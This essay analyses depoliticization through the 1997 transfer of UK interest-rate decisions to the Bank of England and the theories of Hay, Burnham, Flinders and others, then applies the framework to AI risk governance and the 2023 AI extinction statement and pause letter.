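# Depoliticization and the Governance of AI Risk

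## What depoliticization means

Depoliticization is the narrowing of the choices on a public matter that are open to democratic debate and decision. Political scientists apply the word to events as different as a minister handing a decision to an expert committee, a subject dropping out of public debate and becoming a private worry, and a politician telling voters that only one course is possible. By 1962, the Swedish sociologist Ulf Himmelstrand was using it to describe politics reduced to "a dull, technical discussion about means for promoting goals questioned by none". The chapter *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism* presents this line as an early statement of the idea. Much of the current literature developed in Britain after 2001 and focused on the New Labour governments of Tony Blair and Gordon Brown. A stock example is the transfer of interest-rate decisions to the Bank of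 England, the country's central bank, in May 1997.

### Interest rates in May 1997

Before May 1997 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, set the official interest rate. He took advice at monthly meetings with the Governor of the Bank of England, but the rate was "his decision alone", according to an MP in Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament. On 6 May, four days after taking office, Gordon Brown raised the rate from 6% to 6.25% and, in the same announcement, gave up the power to set it. According to the Debt Management Office's *Statement by the Chancellor on the central economic objectives* (1997), he wanted to remove the suspicion that party politics was swaying interest rates. He also thought that weak confidence in the old arrangements was one reason Britain paid higher long-term rates than most of its competitors.

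The power went to a new nine-member Monetary Policy Committee, which decides by majority vote. Brown's terms, in the Debt Management Office's *Letter to the Governor on the new Monetary Policy Framework* (1997), and the Act Parliament passed the next year divided the work as follows.

| Matter | Who decided before | Who decided after |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation target | Government | Government |
| Monthly interest rate | Chancellor, after the Governor's advice | Monetary Policy Committee |
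| Seats on the committee | (no committee) | Government, for the Governor, two deputies and four outside experts; Governor, for two more, after consulting the Chancellor |
| Orders to the Bank on monetary policy | Treasury, under a general power of direction from 1946 | Treasury, only in "extreme economic circumstances" |
| Exchange-rate regime | Government | Government |
| Management of government debt | Bank, as the government's agent | Treasury |

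Ministers therefore choose seven of the nine members, and one function moved towards the Treasury while another moved away from it. Under the section of the Act reproduced in Better Regulation's *Reserve powers*, a Treasury order using the emergency power lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. Parliament also ranked the Bank's aims. Section 11, in *Role of the Bank* (1998), requires the Bank to maintain price stability and, only "subject to that", to support the government's policy on growth and employment. Some newspapers complained that a Bank with no say over its own target was not properly independent, but the Governor disagreed. According to a record in the Bank of England archive, he told the Bank's directors that setting the target was a political responsibility and that implementing it was the technical part.

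The most visible change was in what ministers could say when interest rates rose. The committee raised the rate to 6.5% after its first meeting (Bank of England, *Monetary operations*, 1997), and by November it stood at 7.25%. In written answers to MPs that month (Hansard, 1997), Brown said "I increased interest rates by ¼ point in May" and that since then "the Committee has raised rates" by a further point. When one MP asked for a statement about his responsibility for interest-rate levels, Brown replied that the government's role was to set the objectives and the Bank's was to take the operational decisions. In June 1998, with the rate at 7.5%, a peer asked whether the government approved of the latest rise, and the minister answered that the Chancellor does not comment on the committee's month-to-month decisions (Hansard, 1998). A Chancellor could not have given that reply before May 1997,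 because he set the rate himself.

### "At one remove"

Most later writers quote the political economist Peter Burnham's 2001 definition of depoliticization as "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making". Under this definition, ministers distance themselves from a decision's political character, meaning its standing as a choice for which they answer, but their influence over the outcome may stay the same or even grow. *Depoliticisation, economic crisis and political management* develops this reading, arguing that state managers who put the contested side of governing at one remove may "paradoxically enhance political control".

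The Bank fits that description better than the word "independence" suggests. ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs independence should stay but machinery can improve* (2026) summarises the Bank's evidence to a 2026 parliamentary inquiry into its status. British ministers set the committee's remit every year, while other countries review theirs perhaps every five years. Ministers also have some discretion over appointments, which is somewhat less common among major advanced economies.

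Burnham's phrase describes a technique but leaves open whether it is bad, and writers disagree about this. Leighton, in *Why We Hate politics by Colin Hay*, notes that Brown liked to cite the Bank of England's independence as evidence of his democratic credentials, and objects that giving power away to depoliticize it differs from giving it away so that people can deliberate together. Colin Hay, the political scientist whose book Leighton was reviewing, is harsher. In *Why Westminster must put its house in order*, he calls Brown the architect of much of New Labour's depoliticization and wants politicians to take tough decisions themselves instead of subcontracting them. Andrew Bailey, the present Governor, defends independence in LBC's *Central banks face ‘serious challenge’ from populism, says Bank of England boss*, arguing that it insulates the Bank from short-term pressure and gets its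 legitimacy from the Parliament that delegated the power.

The inflation record is the usual evidence for Bailey's side. Consumer prices have risen by an average of 2.5% a year since 1997, against 7.3% between 1967 and 1997, according to figures ABC Money takes from the committee of MPs running the inquiry. The comparison is weaker than it looks because inflation targeting came before independence, which makes their effects hard to separate. Brown inherited a target of "2.5% or less" from his predecessors (Bank of England, 1997). The Bank also concedes that inflation has run well above target for much of the past five years. An arrangement can depoliticize a decision and still be a good one, but the rest of this analysis relies only on the claim that it can depoliticize the decision.

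### Hay's map

Hay asks a more basic question than Burnham does, namely what makes something political. *Why We Hate Politics* (2007), as quoted by Leighton, defines politics as "the capacity for agency and deliberation in situations of genuine collective or social choice". If fate or nature settles a matter, there is nothing to deliberate about, and if it concerns only one person, there is no collective choice. A matter therefore becomes more political as people realize they have a choice about it, then argue about it together, then bring it to a government.

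Hay turns those degrees into four places a matter can occupy. The realm of necessity, at the bottom, holds whatever people believe nobody can change. The private sphere, where individuals and households choose for themselves, is above it. The public sphere comes next, and there citizens, the press and organisations outside the core of government argue about a matter or run it. Hay puts quasi-independent bodies such as central banks in the public sphere. The governmental sphere, where ministers and legislators decide, is at the top.

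Upward movement is politicization. Hay's historical example of the lowest step is the questioning of religious authority and taboo, which, with the help of science, turned things people had taken as given into things they could choose. The smacking of children shows the higher steps. It is in the private sphere as long as everyone regards it as a parent's own business. It enters the public sphere when campaigners argue that it harms children and parents answer them, and the governmental sphere when ministers have to decide whether to legislate.

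Depoliticization moves an issue in the opposite direction. In one of Hay's examples, a government that might have regulated polluters leaves environmental damage to the choices of shoppers, which moves the issue to the private sphere. If people then conclude that climate change is beyond anyone's control, the issue has moved to the realm of necessity. Interest rates moved only one step in 1997, from the governmental to the public sphere. The privatisations of the 1980s went further, because the market replaced government outright.

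*Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism* criticizes Hay's scheme as too tidy because it records where issues go without explaining why they keep going the same way. Hay gives some weight to neoliberal ideas but locates their effect in the perceptions of voters and politicians, whereas the chapter looks to liberalism itself as a way of governing. It argues that economists make markets look like natural forces, while the state intervenes at every step to keep them working. The chapter would also replace the ladder with a cycle in which depoliticization provokes its own resistance. This criticism seems right about causes, but it weakens the scheme less as a way of sorting cases, since one can say where a decision went before knowing why.

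A different weakness matters more for sorting. The ladder gives each matter a single position, and some matters seem to have two.

### Three forms

Matt Wood and Matthew Flinders treated each of Hay's three downward steps as a separate form of depoliticization. Wood explains in *Rethinking Depoliticisation* that earlier studies had looked almost entirely at ministers and neglected the press, interest groups and ordinary conversation.

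*Governmental* depoliticization is the form Burnham described. Ministers pass a decision to technocrats or to an arm's-length body, a public organisation that they set up and fund but do not direct day to day. Examples are the Monetary Policy Committee and the Office for Budget Responsibility, which judges the British government's fiscal plans.

*Societal* depoliticization happens when journalists, campaigners, politicians and celebrities discuss an issue less and people come to treat it as private. It doesn't require a transfer of powers. Smacking children, for example, would be depoliticized in this way if campaigners stopped talking about it and parents went back to regarding discipline as nobody else's business.

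*Discursive* depoliticization means presenting an issue as fate, as necessity, or as having only one rational answer. Politicians do this when they describe austerity as the natural course of government policy. Wood's other example is immigration, where the public debate may be very loud and yet cover only one option, limiting immigration as far as possible. Attempts at discursive depoliticization do not always succeed. Writing after the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower, a London housing block, Wood described efforts to blame the disaster on human error and so keep the funding and management of social housing out of the discussion. Those efforts appeared to have failed, though he added that the government had largely kept systemic questions about housing finance out of the public inquiry by setting its terms.

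Distinguishing the forms of depoliticization is useful when one occurs without another. Wood gives the examples of in-vitro fertilisation and prostitution, which governments may handle at arm's length while the public argues fiercely over what society should do about them. Interest rates likewise remained in dispute after the government stopped setting them. A week after the rise to 7.5% in June 1998, peers of several persuasions attacked it in debate (Hansard 1998). A Labour peer feared for manufacturing jobs. Lord Clark of Kempston thought it "quite wrong" of the Chancellor "to shrug off responsibility". Lord Mackay of Ardbrecknish cited a Glencoe ice-axe maker that had closed with the loss of eight jobs, and blamed the closure partly on the high pound. The minister answered that the government had "devolved" decisions on short-term rates but kept control of policy as a whole.

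Wood is not quite consistent about whether delegation alone counts as depoliticization. In the post that mentions Grenfell, he says we see "depoliticisation in action" if delegation comes with a decline in public opposition. The Bank in 1998 would hardly meet that stricter test, though it is a plain case of the governmental form in the threefold scheme. Treating delegation and declining opposition separately avoids having to choose between the two definitions.

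Public pressure may itself cause depoliticization. Flinders and Wood, in *When Democracy Fails*, argue that loud and constant public demands lead politicians to distance themselves from the governed to keep their capacity to act, and that this distance provokes louder demands. Wamsley (2024), in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*, notes that recent work has turned to the populist backlash, in which parties on the left and the nationalist right reopen policies that had been left to experts. Political scientists call bringing a matter back into public argument or under direct political decision repoliticization. The Bank of England is going through a mild version. In September 2026, MPs opened an inquiry into whether its independence is still fit for purpose, as Investment Week reported in *MPs to put Bank of England independence under scrutiny in inquiry* (2026).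 The right-wing populist party Reform UK attacks the Bank's bond sales but, LBC reports, has committed itself to keeping the Bank independent, so a party can oppose an expert body's decisions while accepting that experts should make them.

### Three questions and a baseline

The three forms translate into three questions that one can put to any case:

1. Did the decision move, and to whom?
2. Is the matter still publicly contested?
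3. Are alternatives presented as possible?

For interest rates, the answer to the first question is partly yes. A committee that ministers mostly appoint took over the monthly decision, while the government kept control of the target. On the second question, the House of Lords in 1998 and the inquiry of 2026 are enough to show that the contest continues.

The third is harder, and the Commons debate in Hansard's *Bank of England Bill* shows why. Alistair Darling, who introduced the bill for the government, told MPs that in the long term price stability was the only way to high and sustainable growth. That comes close to presenting the ranking of aims as a necessity. Dafydd Wigley answered with an alternative, the United States, where in his account the Federal Reserve treats inflation, growth and employment as equally important targets. Kenneth Clarke, Brown's predecessor as Chancellor, agreed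 that low inflation normally goes with high employment. But he asked why the inflation target should take precedence in all circumstances, even after an economic shock, and Darling conceded that there could be a tension in the short term. Darling's opponents contested what he was presenting as settled, so the answer depends on whose speech one reads. Anyone judging whether an issue has been discursively depoliticized has to specify who is speaking and whether anyone contradicted them.

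An issue that was never under political control cannot be removed from it, so any claim that a decision moved needs a baseline that states who held the decision before, and from what date. The Bank of England is an unusually clear case, because a named minister set the rate in May and a committee set it in June. Even here, the choice of date matters. Diane Abbott, a Labour MP, asked Darling how one could modernise the economy by returning to arrangements last seen in the 1930s under Montagu Norman, then the Bank's Governor. *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* (Salib and Ghazaleh, 2025) similarly describes the Bank as an institution that had long resisted outside definition of its role. The reform took a decision away from ministers if the baseline is 1946, when Parliament nationalised the Bank and gave the Treasury power to direct it, but compared with the 1930s it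 looks more like a partial return to the earlier arrangements, this time with aims that Parliament had written down.

AI risk invites this analysis because many of the theory's warning signs appear together. Much of the knowledge needed to judge the dangers is technical and held by the companies that build the systems. Governments have responded with international panels of scientists and with AI safety institutes, which test advanced models but usually cannot regulate them. Companies have made safety commitments that are not legally binding. Some of the best-known warnings concern human extinction, which hardly anyone favours, so only the means seem left to discuss. Other writers speak of "structural risk", harm that comes from changed incentives and environments rather than a single culprit or malfunction. That language could direct readers towards political choices or away from them. But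 the baseline is much less clear than it was for interest rates. In most countries no minister has decided which model a company may train, so a new testing institute can resemble the Monetary Policy Committee and still move the issue up Hay's map, from the private sphere towards the governmental one. The claim that such a body kept AI out of politics is different, because it assumes that politicians would otherwise have made the decision themselves. Supporting it requires evidence of that alternative, such as a bill that its sponsors dropped or a power that ministers announced and then abandoned.

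The three questions call for different kinds of evidence. Institutional histories and records of what companies promised and then did can establish who holds a decision and who held it before, but they reveal little about how the public understood the change. Close reading can establish whether a text leaves room for alternatives, and coding large sets of texts can show how often texts leave none, but neither method can show that readers believed what they read. Surveys and experiments can measure how a message changes people's concern or their support for a policy, though they often test a single message and measure its effect a short time later. Legislatures and elections show whether people are arguing and about what, but a lack of debate may mean either that the issue has left politics or that it has not yet entered it. Theory supplies the categories for all of this research, but it can't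 establish that a particular decision moved.

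## Three tactics governments use, and what they achieve

The transfer of interest-rate decisions in 1997 was one of several techniques that British governments have used to distance themselves from decisions. In 2006 Matthew Flinders and another British political scientist, Jim Buller, described these techniques at three levels. The *principle* is a government's belief that it should govern some matter indirectly, or persuade voters that they can't reasonably hold it responsible. The *tactic* is the general method, and the *tool* is the particular instrument. In 1997 the principle was that party politics should stay out of interest rates, the tactic was to appoint others to set them, and the tool was the Monetary Policy Committee.

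Flinders and Buller distinguished three tactics, which governments often combine.

| Tactic | What ministers do | Typical tools | British examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Set broad aims and appoint others to take the decisions | Agencies, boards, commissions | Monetary Policy Committee, Prison Service |
| Rule-based | Adopt a rule that limits their own later choices | Currency pegs, money-supply targets, borrowing limits | Gold standard, monetarism, Exchange Rate Mechanism |
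| Preference-shaping | Persuade people that the matter is beyond political control | Speeches, manifestos, official reports | Globalization as an outside force |

### Agencies

In the institutional tactic, a minister sets the framework as principal, and an appointed official or board works within it day to day as agent. Conservative governments did this on a large scale after 1988, when they moved work such as paying benefits and running prisons into "Next Steps" agencies. New Labour built on that approach, as an article on an LSE blog points out, and added bodies such as the National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments.

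### Rules

Ministers can also bind themselves to a rule, without delegating decisions to an agent. Under the gold standard, a country fixed its currency to a weight of gold, so a government that was losing gold had to raise interest rates or cut spending whatever its voters wanted. Supporters saw this as an advantage. Sir John Bradbury, a former head of the Treasury, recommended the gold standard to Winston Churchill in 1925 as "knave-proof", and Churchill, then Chancellor, restored the pre-war rate. In August 1931 the Labour cabinet split over cutting unemployment benefit to protect the pound. The coalition that replaced it left the gold standard within a month.

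The next rule came from monetarism, the doctrine that growth in the money supply determines inflation. In March 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government published targets for monetary growth over several years, starting at 7 to 11%. High interest rates could then look like the result of the target, so ministers did not have to defend each rise as a choice. But the money supply grew much faster than the target in the first year. Because the targets had been announced in a Budget, a Chancellor could drop them in a later one, and by the middle of the decade ministers had given up on the measure.

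The Exchange Rate Mechanism, which held European currencies within agreed bands of one another, looked harder to escape. Britain joined in October 1990 at 2.95 German marks to the pound, plus or minus 6%. To keep the pound in its band, Britain had to keep its interest rates close to or above Germany's, which the German central bank held high after reunification. During the recession, British ministers could therefore tell voters that the commitment ruled out faster rate cuts. Inflation fell from nearly 11% to under 4% in two years. On 16 September 1992, known as Black Wednesday, investors sold pounds faster than the Bank of England could buy them. The government raised interest rates from 10% to 12%, announced 15% for the following day, and suspended Britain's membership that evening.

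Ministers took the blame. John Major had been Chancellor when Britain joined the Exchange Rate Mechanism and was Prime Minister when it left, and his party's reputation for economic competence did not recover before it lost the 1997 election. For two years, ministers could respond to complaints about interest rates by pointing to the exchange-rate rule. When the rule failed, they had to defend both the rates and their decision to adopt it.

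Later rules were domestic. Brown's "golden rule" of 1997 required that, over an economic cycle, the government borrow only to invest. The Treasury decided when the cycle began, and in 2005 it moved the starting date back two years, which made the rule easier to meet. Wamsley observes that British politicians often break or adjust fiscal rules, yet the rules remain central to policy. Several scholars he cites conclude that such rules mainly serve to display discipline and credibility.

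### "No choice"

Governments that use preference-shaping present a policy as unavoidable, without handing decisions to another body or binding anyone to a rule. Tony Blair told his party's conference in 2005 that one might as well debate "whether autumn should follow summer" as debate globalization. Such statements assume that capital moves freely, that investors desert governments that tax or borrow too much, and that any party in office must therefore follow much the same policy. Hay, as summarised by Wamsley, contrasts this approach with Thatcher's. He argues that the New Right sold markets with a moral story about national crisis, while the Third Way, the centrist politics of Blair and his allies, calmly presented similar policies as inevitable. Hay traces much of the supposed compulsion to choices that politicians made at home.

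This tactic is discursive depoliticization as practiced by politicians. It is also the easiest of the three to use outside government, since a company director or a scientist can call a development inevitable as easily as a minister can.

### Why governments do it

Flinders and Buller list three motives: credibility, relief from overload, and protection from blame.

The case for credibility comes from economics, and Wamsley traces it to work of the 1970s and 1980s, including a 1983 model by Robert Barro and David Gordon. In a simple version, p is inflation and e is the inflation that workers and firms expected when they agreed wages. Surprise inflation lowers real wages and raises employment, so the government gains b for every point by which p exceeds e. Inflation also does harm, which the model counts as ap²/2. The government's payoff is

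b(p − e) − ap²/2.

Once wages are agreed, e is fixed, and the government does best by choosing p = b/a. Workers and firms can work this out too, so they expect b/a from the start. Because inflation doesn't surprise them, employment doesn't rise, and the country has inflation of b/a when it could have had none. Promising zero inflation doesn't help, because the government would gain by breaking the promise as soon as people believed it. Inflation is lower if the government hands the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more (a larger a) or has no election to win (a smaller b).

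The credibility argument is strong where this kind of temptation exists. A minister who uses it to justify handing over prisons or hospitals would have to show that a similar temptation exists there.

The argument that depoliticization relieves overloaded governments has a more political history. In the 1970s some political scientists argued that vote-seeking politicians, expanding bureaucracies and militant interest groups were placing more demands on the state than it could meet, and that countries were becoming ungovernable. On this view, handing work to agencies or markets would free ministers to focus on strategy. According to Wamsley, elites also used this argument to justify shielding economic policy from organised labour, whose demands the theory treated as part of the problem.

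Burnham stresses the desire to avoid blame as a motive for delegating. A minister who delegates to gain credibility must really lose control over the decision, whereas one who delegates to avoid blame only needs to appear to have lost it. Evidence that the minister still influences the decision in private therefore weakens the claim that a government delegated for credibility, but it is what one would expect if the government delegated to avoid blame.

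### The politics that remains

Flinders and Buller doubted that any of the tactics removes politics. They described "arena-shifting," in which people go on fighting over the matter in a different place and under different rules. They also noted that ministers keep informal means of control and that delegation can draw more attention to the matter.

The Prison Service shows both. After it became an agency in 1993, the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, answered for policy and its director general, Derek Lewis, for operations. In January 1995, three prisoners escaped from Parkhurst, a high-security jail. The official inquiry found that the agency had sent ministers about a thousand documents in four months, which is hard to reconcile with an arm's-length relationship. Howard dismissed Lewis that October and maintained that the failures were operational, while Lewis complained of constant interference.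 In 1997 a television interviewer asked Howard about a dozen times whether he had threatened to overrule Lewis, in what became one of the most famous interviews in British broadcasting. Separating policy from operations gave Howard someone to dismiss, but it also made his alleged interference in operations damaging to him.

NICE attracted attention for a different reason. It gave patients' groups and newspapers a single body to attack and a dated decision to attack it for. Before it opened in 1999, local health authorities often decided whether to pay for an expensive drug, and many refusals went unnoticed nationally. In 2005 the Health Secretary, Patricia Hewitt, pressed local health bodies over the breast-cancer drug Herceptin before NICE had finished assessing it. The coalition government formed in 2010 went further by creating a Cancer Drugs Fund, which paid for drugs that NICE had rejected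 or not yet judged.

It is difficult to say how typical these cases are. Reardon and Marsden (2020), in *Exploring the role of the state in the depoliticisation of UK transport policy*, note that scholars have often called for empirical studies of how issues move in and out of politics but have carried out few. They followed transport policy for thirty years, longer than most studies do, and found that infrastructure spending seemed to have become accepted again as the main solution. A study of only part of that period could have made a temporary result look lasting.

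### What the framework leaves out

Flinders and Buller describe what governments do, and Hay maps where issues go. Their critics ask why governments do it and whom it serves, but disagree about the answer. NICE is a convenient case for comparing these accounts. In Flinders and Buller's terms, it is an institutional tactic, in which ministers appoint experts who then take the blame for refusals.

In *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism*, Alen Toplišek looks for the standard by which people judge a policy. He draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that since the eighteenth century liberal governments have treated the market as the test of whether they govern correctly. Toplišek's example is Mark Carney, who considered a more flexible inflation target before he became Governor of the Bank of England in 2013 but put price and financial stability first once in office.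 The example is weaker than Toplišek suggests, because in August 2013 Carney's committee said it would not consider raising interest rates until unemployment fell to 7%, although it made the pledge conditional on price and financial stability. Applied to NICE, the approach would direct attention to the roughly £20,000 to £30,000 for an additional year of healthy life that the institute long used to judge value for money. This standard turns an argument about what sick people are owed into one about price, a change that a researcher would miss by recording only the transfer of decisions from minister to institute.

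Wamsley thinks both main British theories fail to explain change. Burnham combines an account of ministers avoiding blame with Open Marxism, a theory in which every capitalist state must keep economics apart from politics. If the state always does this, the theory can't identify particular acts of depoliticization or explain why politics returns. Hay's approach can identify them, but it largely leaves out the balance of power that makes one set of ideas prevail. Wamsley turns instead to the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who counted churches, unions and the press as part of the state in a wide sense and thought that ruling groups govern largely by winning consent. When consent fails, voters desert the parties that used to represent them. Wamsley reads the populism that followed the 2008 financial crisis as a failure of this kind, brought on by decades of insulated decision-making.

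A follower of Wamsley would ask why a body like NICE appeared when it did, which social groups accepted it, and whether later anger at it was part of a wider revolt. But Wamsley also expects expert bodies to keep gaining power during the backlash. He cites the autumn of 2022, when the Bank of England's response to Liz Truss's unfunded tax cuts helped return control of economic policy to the Treasury, the Bank and the Office for Budget Responsibility. His theory is hard to refute with a single case because it predicts both a revolt against expert bodies and their survival.

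Bob Jessop examines how depoliticization can limit what gets debated. *Repoliticizing Depoliticization* (Jessop, 2014) separates the *polity* (the boundary between political and other matters), *politics* (the struggle to influence the state) and *policy* (particular decisions). Governments can depoliticize at one level while conflict continues at another. Jessop's example is the American dispute over the "fiscal cliff", the tax rises and spending cuts due to take effect at the start of 2013. A bipartisan commission, whose leading members were known deficit hawks from both parties, had earlier drafted a plan to reduce the deficit. In Jessop's account, the dispute that followed took cuts to social programmes for granted, while corporate tax breaks and financial regulation received little scrutiny. He goes too far in claiming that the commission never seriously examined defence spending, since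 its plan included caps on security budgets. His general point still holds, and Wood's immigration example also fits it. Applying Jessop's approach to NICE would mean examining what the disputes over individual drugs left unquestioned, such as manufacturers' prices or the size of the health budget.

Jessop also treats redrawing the boundary as an exercise of state power. His formula for the state is "government + governance in the shadow of hierarchy", meaning that private or expert bodies may do the governing while the state keeps the ability to rearrange them. Foster, Kerr and Byrne (2014), in *Rolling back to roll forward*, make the stronger claim that depoliticization masks an expansion of the state, which governs through new techniques while it seems to withdraw. The example of NICE partly supports this claim. Since 2002 the NHS has had a legal duty to fund treatments that NICE recommends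 in its formal appraisals. Ministers stepped back from individual decisions, but central bodies gained power over spending that local managers and doctors had controlled. This growth in power is not evidence that anyone meant to hide it.

Burnham, in *Depoliticisation*, would confine the concept to what state managers do in a crisis, because broader uses lead to the claim that "depoliticisation is everywhere". The concept also should not be tied too closely to the market politics of recent decades, because the strategies are older than that. *Neo-liberalism, crisis and the contradictions of depoliticisation* notes that governments pursued them under Keynesian regimes, which managed demand to keep employment high, and the gold standard is an even earlier example.

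The narrow version is better for establishing that a decision moved, because it requires a named power and a date. The wider theories are useful for deciding what to check next, and some of their suggestions can be tested, for example by counting the duties that a new body imposes or listing the options that nobody in a debate mentioned. The claim that a whole society is losing faith in its political parties needs evidence from many countries over many years.

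### The defence of delegation

Some writers think delegation is right in certain cases, even though it takes decisions away from elected politicians. Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist who wrote on European regulation in the 1990s, gave two reasons. An agency can build expertise that a legislature lacks, and it can keep to a long-term policy when politicians would be tempted to abandon it before an election. The second reason holds only if the agency is independent, since an agency that does whatever the minister wants makes the policy no more credible than the minister's own promise would.

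Under Majone's conditions, the law should give the agency narrow, clear aims, and the agency should publish reasons for its decisions, hear the people affected and answer to the courts. Above all, it should handle matters in which everyone can gain, such as product safety, while elected majorities decide on policies that take from some citizens to give to others.

That last condition is hard to apply. Low inflation may benefit almost everyone in the long run, but a rise in interest rates helps savers and hurts borrowers and exporters straight away. If the high pound did help to close the Glencoe ice-axe maker, its workers suffered a loss that others did not. Under Majone's test, the Bank would keep prices stable and ministers would handle any compensation for those who lose by it.

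Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, starts from the motives of politicians. His *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) argues that representatives must govern because government by constant referendum would be unworkable and would harm deliberation. But he also argues that leaving control wholly or mainly to representatives creates problems, even when they have the whole community's interests at heart. Electoral boundaries are the clearest case, because the politicians who would draw them stand to win or lose seats. Criminal sentencing is another, because after a horrifying crime any restraint can lose politicians votes.

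Pettit can call the result democratic because he doesn't equate democracy with elections. In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, Pettit (2002) gives it an electoral side and a contestatory one, and points out that few people would call a country democratic if it had faultless elections but no viable opposition or independent courts. Appointed bodies can belong to the contestatory side when citizens can challenge them. His conditions for such bodies, listed in a lecture handout (Pettit, 2024), are transparent appointment of impartial and qualified people, authority over only one domain, a suitable brief, and suitable checks. He also wants a public ready to protest and organisations that can protest on its behalf. He thinks electing the officials would defeat the purpose by giving them motives that could conflict with their task.

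Critics reply that a right to challenge a decision is worth less than a share in making it, and that expert bodies can restrain a majority as easily as they can improve its decisions. The value of a right to challenge depends largely on whether a challenge can change anything. A challenge to the Bank can have an effect because ministers still set its target and hold an emergency power. The Prison Service of 1995 did worse by Pettit's standard because its brief did not clearly separate policy from operations, and Howard blamed operations while Lewis blamed policy.

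Neither Majone nor Pettit defends preference-shaping. Their conditions apply to a body that has a mandate, gives reasons and is open to challenge. A politician who tells voters that no choice exists has not created such a body.

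## Extinction warnings and the post-political argument

Some political theorists claim that parties, officials and experts in rich democracies now agree on the main goals and argue only about how to manage them. They call this the post-political condition. Their claim is broader than a politician's statement that "there is no choice", which usually defends one policy. Himmelstrand's 1962 complaint about a dull discussion of means that nobody connects to ends also describes this condition. The thesis matters for AI because a warning of human extinction rests on a goal that almost everybody already shares.

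### From Rancière to climate change

The French philosopher Jacques Rancière gave "politics" an unusually narrow meaning in *Disagreement* (1995). He used the word "police" for most of what other people call politics, including administration and bargaining between recognised interests, because these belong to an order that has already settled who has which role and whose speech counts. For him, politics happens only when people whom that order leaves out act as equals anyway. One of his cases is Jeanne Deroin, a French socialist who stood for the legislature in 1849, when women could neither vote nor hold a seat. Her candidacy showed that "universal" suffrage left out half the people. Rancière thought that consensus makes such acts difficult, because once pollsters and experts have counted every group and listed its interests, anyone who protests at being left out seems to be pointing to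 a gap in the data. Davidson (2018), in an encyclopedia entry, warns that this definition excludes many social conflicts from politics.

Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, starts from conflict instead. In *On the Political* (2005), she distinguishes enemies, who want to destroy each other, from adversaries, who accept the same democratic principles but fight over what they mean. She argues that voters need conflict between adversaries because it gives them real alternatives. When the main parties move to the centre and declare left and right out of date, she expects conflict to return in a worse form, as a struggle between good people and bad ones or between the nation and outsiders. One of her examples is Austria, where the two largest parties governed together from 1987. The far-right Freedom Party could present itself as the only real opposition, and its share of the vote rose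 from under 10% in 1986 to nearly 27% in 1999.

In 2010 the geographer Erik Swyngedouw applied these ideas to climate change. He was puzzled that heads of government were talking about the climate more than ever, yet few of them disagreed about what kind of society should come out of the crisis. He blamed several features of the way campaigners, officials and journalists presented the problem.

- *A threat of apocalypse.* People hear that floods, droughts and collapse will follow unless someone acts at once.
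- *Humanity as a single victim.* The danger faces "us", which hides the difference between those who gain from burning fuel and those who lose their homes.
- *An external enemy in place of social causes.* Carbon dioxide becomes the intruder to fight, and the economic arrangements that produce it drop out of view.
- *Management by experts.* Scientists define the safe level, and officials and markets find the way to reach it.
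- *No named opponent.* Nobody has to lose, so no group appears as the one whose interests stand in the way.

He added that such appeals ask the people already in power to act, not to step aside. Swyngedouw doesn't deny that the climate is warming. He objects that anyone who accepts all these features has little left to decide except technical matters, such as the price of an emissions permit. He restated this objection in *The Non-political Politics of Climate Change* (2013), arguing that climate had entered politics around a single idea of a "good" climate, while deeper disagreement had disappeared.

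### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a signed warning of 22 words. The *Statement* says that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The word "extinction" conveys the threat of apocalypse. The signatories are not fatalists, since they treat extinction as a risk that people can reduce, but the climate campaigners Swyngedouw criticised were not fatalists either. The word also presents humanity as a single victim, because extinction would spare nobody and leave no winners. The comparison with pandemics weakens this slightly, because pandemics kill the poor and the old in greater numbers than others.

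The external enemy is the most interesting fit. The sentence says the danger comes "from AI" and doesn't mention the people who build AI, fund it or decide to release it. Yet the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies closest to the frontier, all signed. A critic can fairly say that the wording turned a question about what these people were doing into one about the technology itself.

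Management by experts fits the statement less well. The signatories do not propose that experts should rule, or assign the work to anyone. The statement's expert authority comes from its list of signatories, which the Center sorts into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are listed as scientists, although both run companies, while Sam Altman of OpenAI is listed as a notable figure. A US congressman, Ted Lieu, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed.

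The extinction statement names no opponent. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) comes closest to identifying one when it notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

The sentence therefore has four of the five features, and the fifth in part. The material around it counts against a post-political reading. In the preamble the Center says that experts find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it hopes to "open up discussion". Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. In the press release he also named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, and he addressed the AI industry and governments directly. Public argument over the warning began the same day. The Los Angeles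 Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in the rest of its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. If the public is asking whether the signatories have a commercial motive, it is still contesting the matter.

The comparison with nuclear war also fits poorly with the thesis. Nuclear war threatened everybody and nobody campaigned in favour of it, yet it was one of the most divisive subjects of the 1980s. About a million people gathered in New York in June 1982 to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and a year later the British Labour Party fought and lost an election on a non-nuclear defence policy. Fear of annihilation fed those disputes because campaigners tied it to particular missiles and to the governments that wanted to deploy them. A follower of Swyngedouw could reply, correctly, that the statement makes no such connection. But then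 the failure to name a decision and a decision-maker is what closes down choice, since apocalyptic language can be used with or without them.

### The letter of March 2023

Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, had published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter calls on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs can't arrange this quickly. The institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

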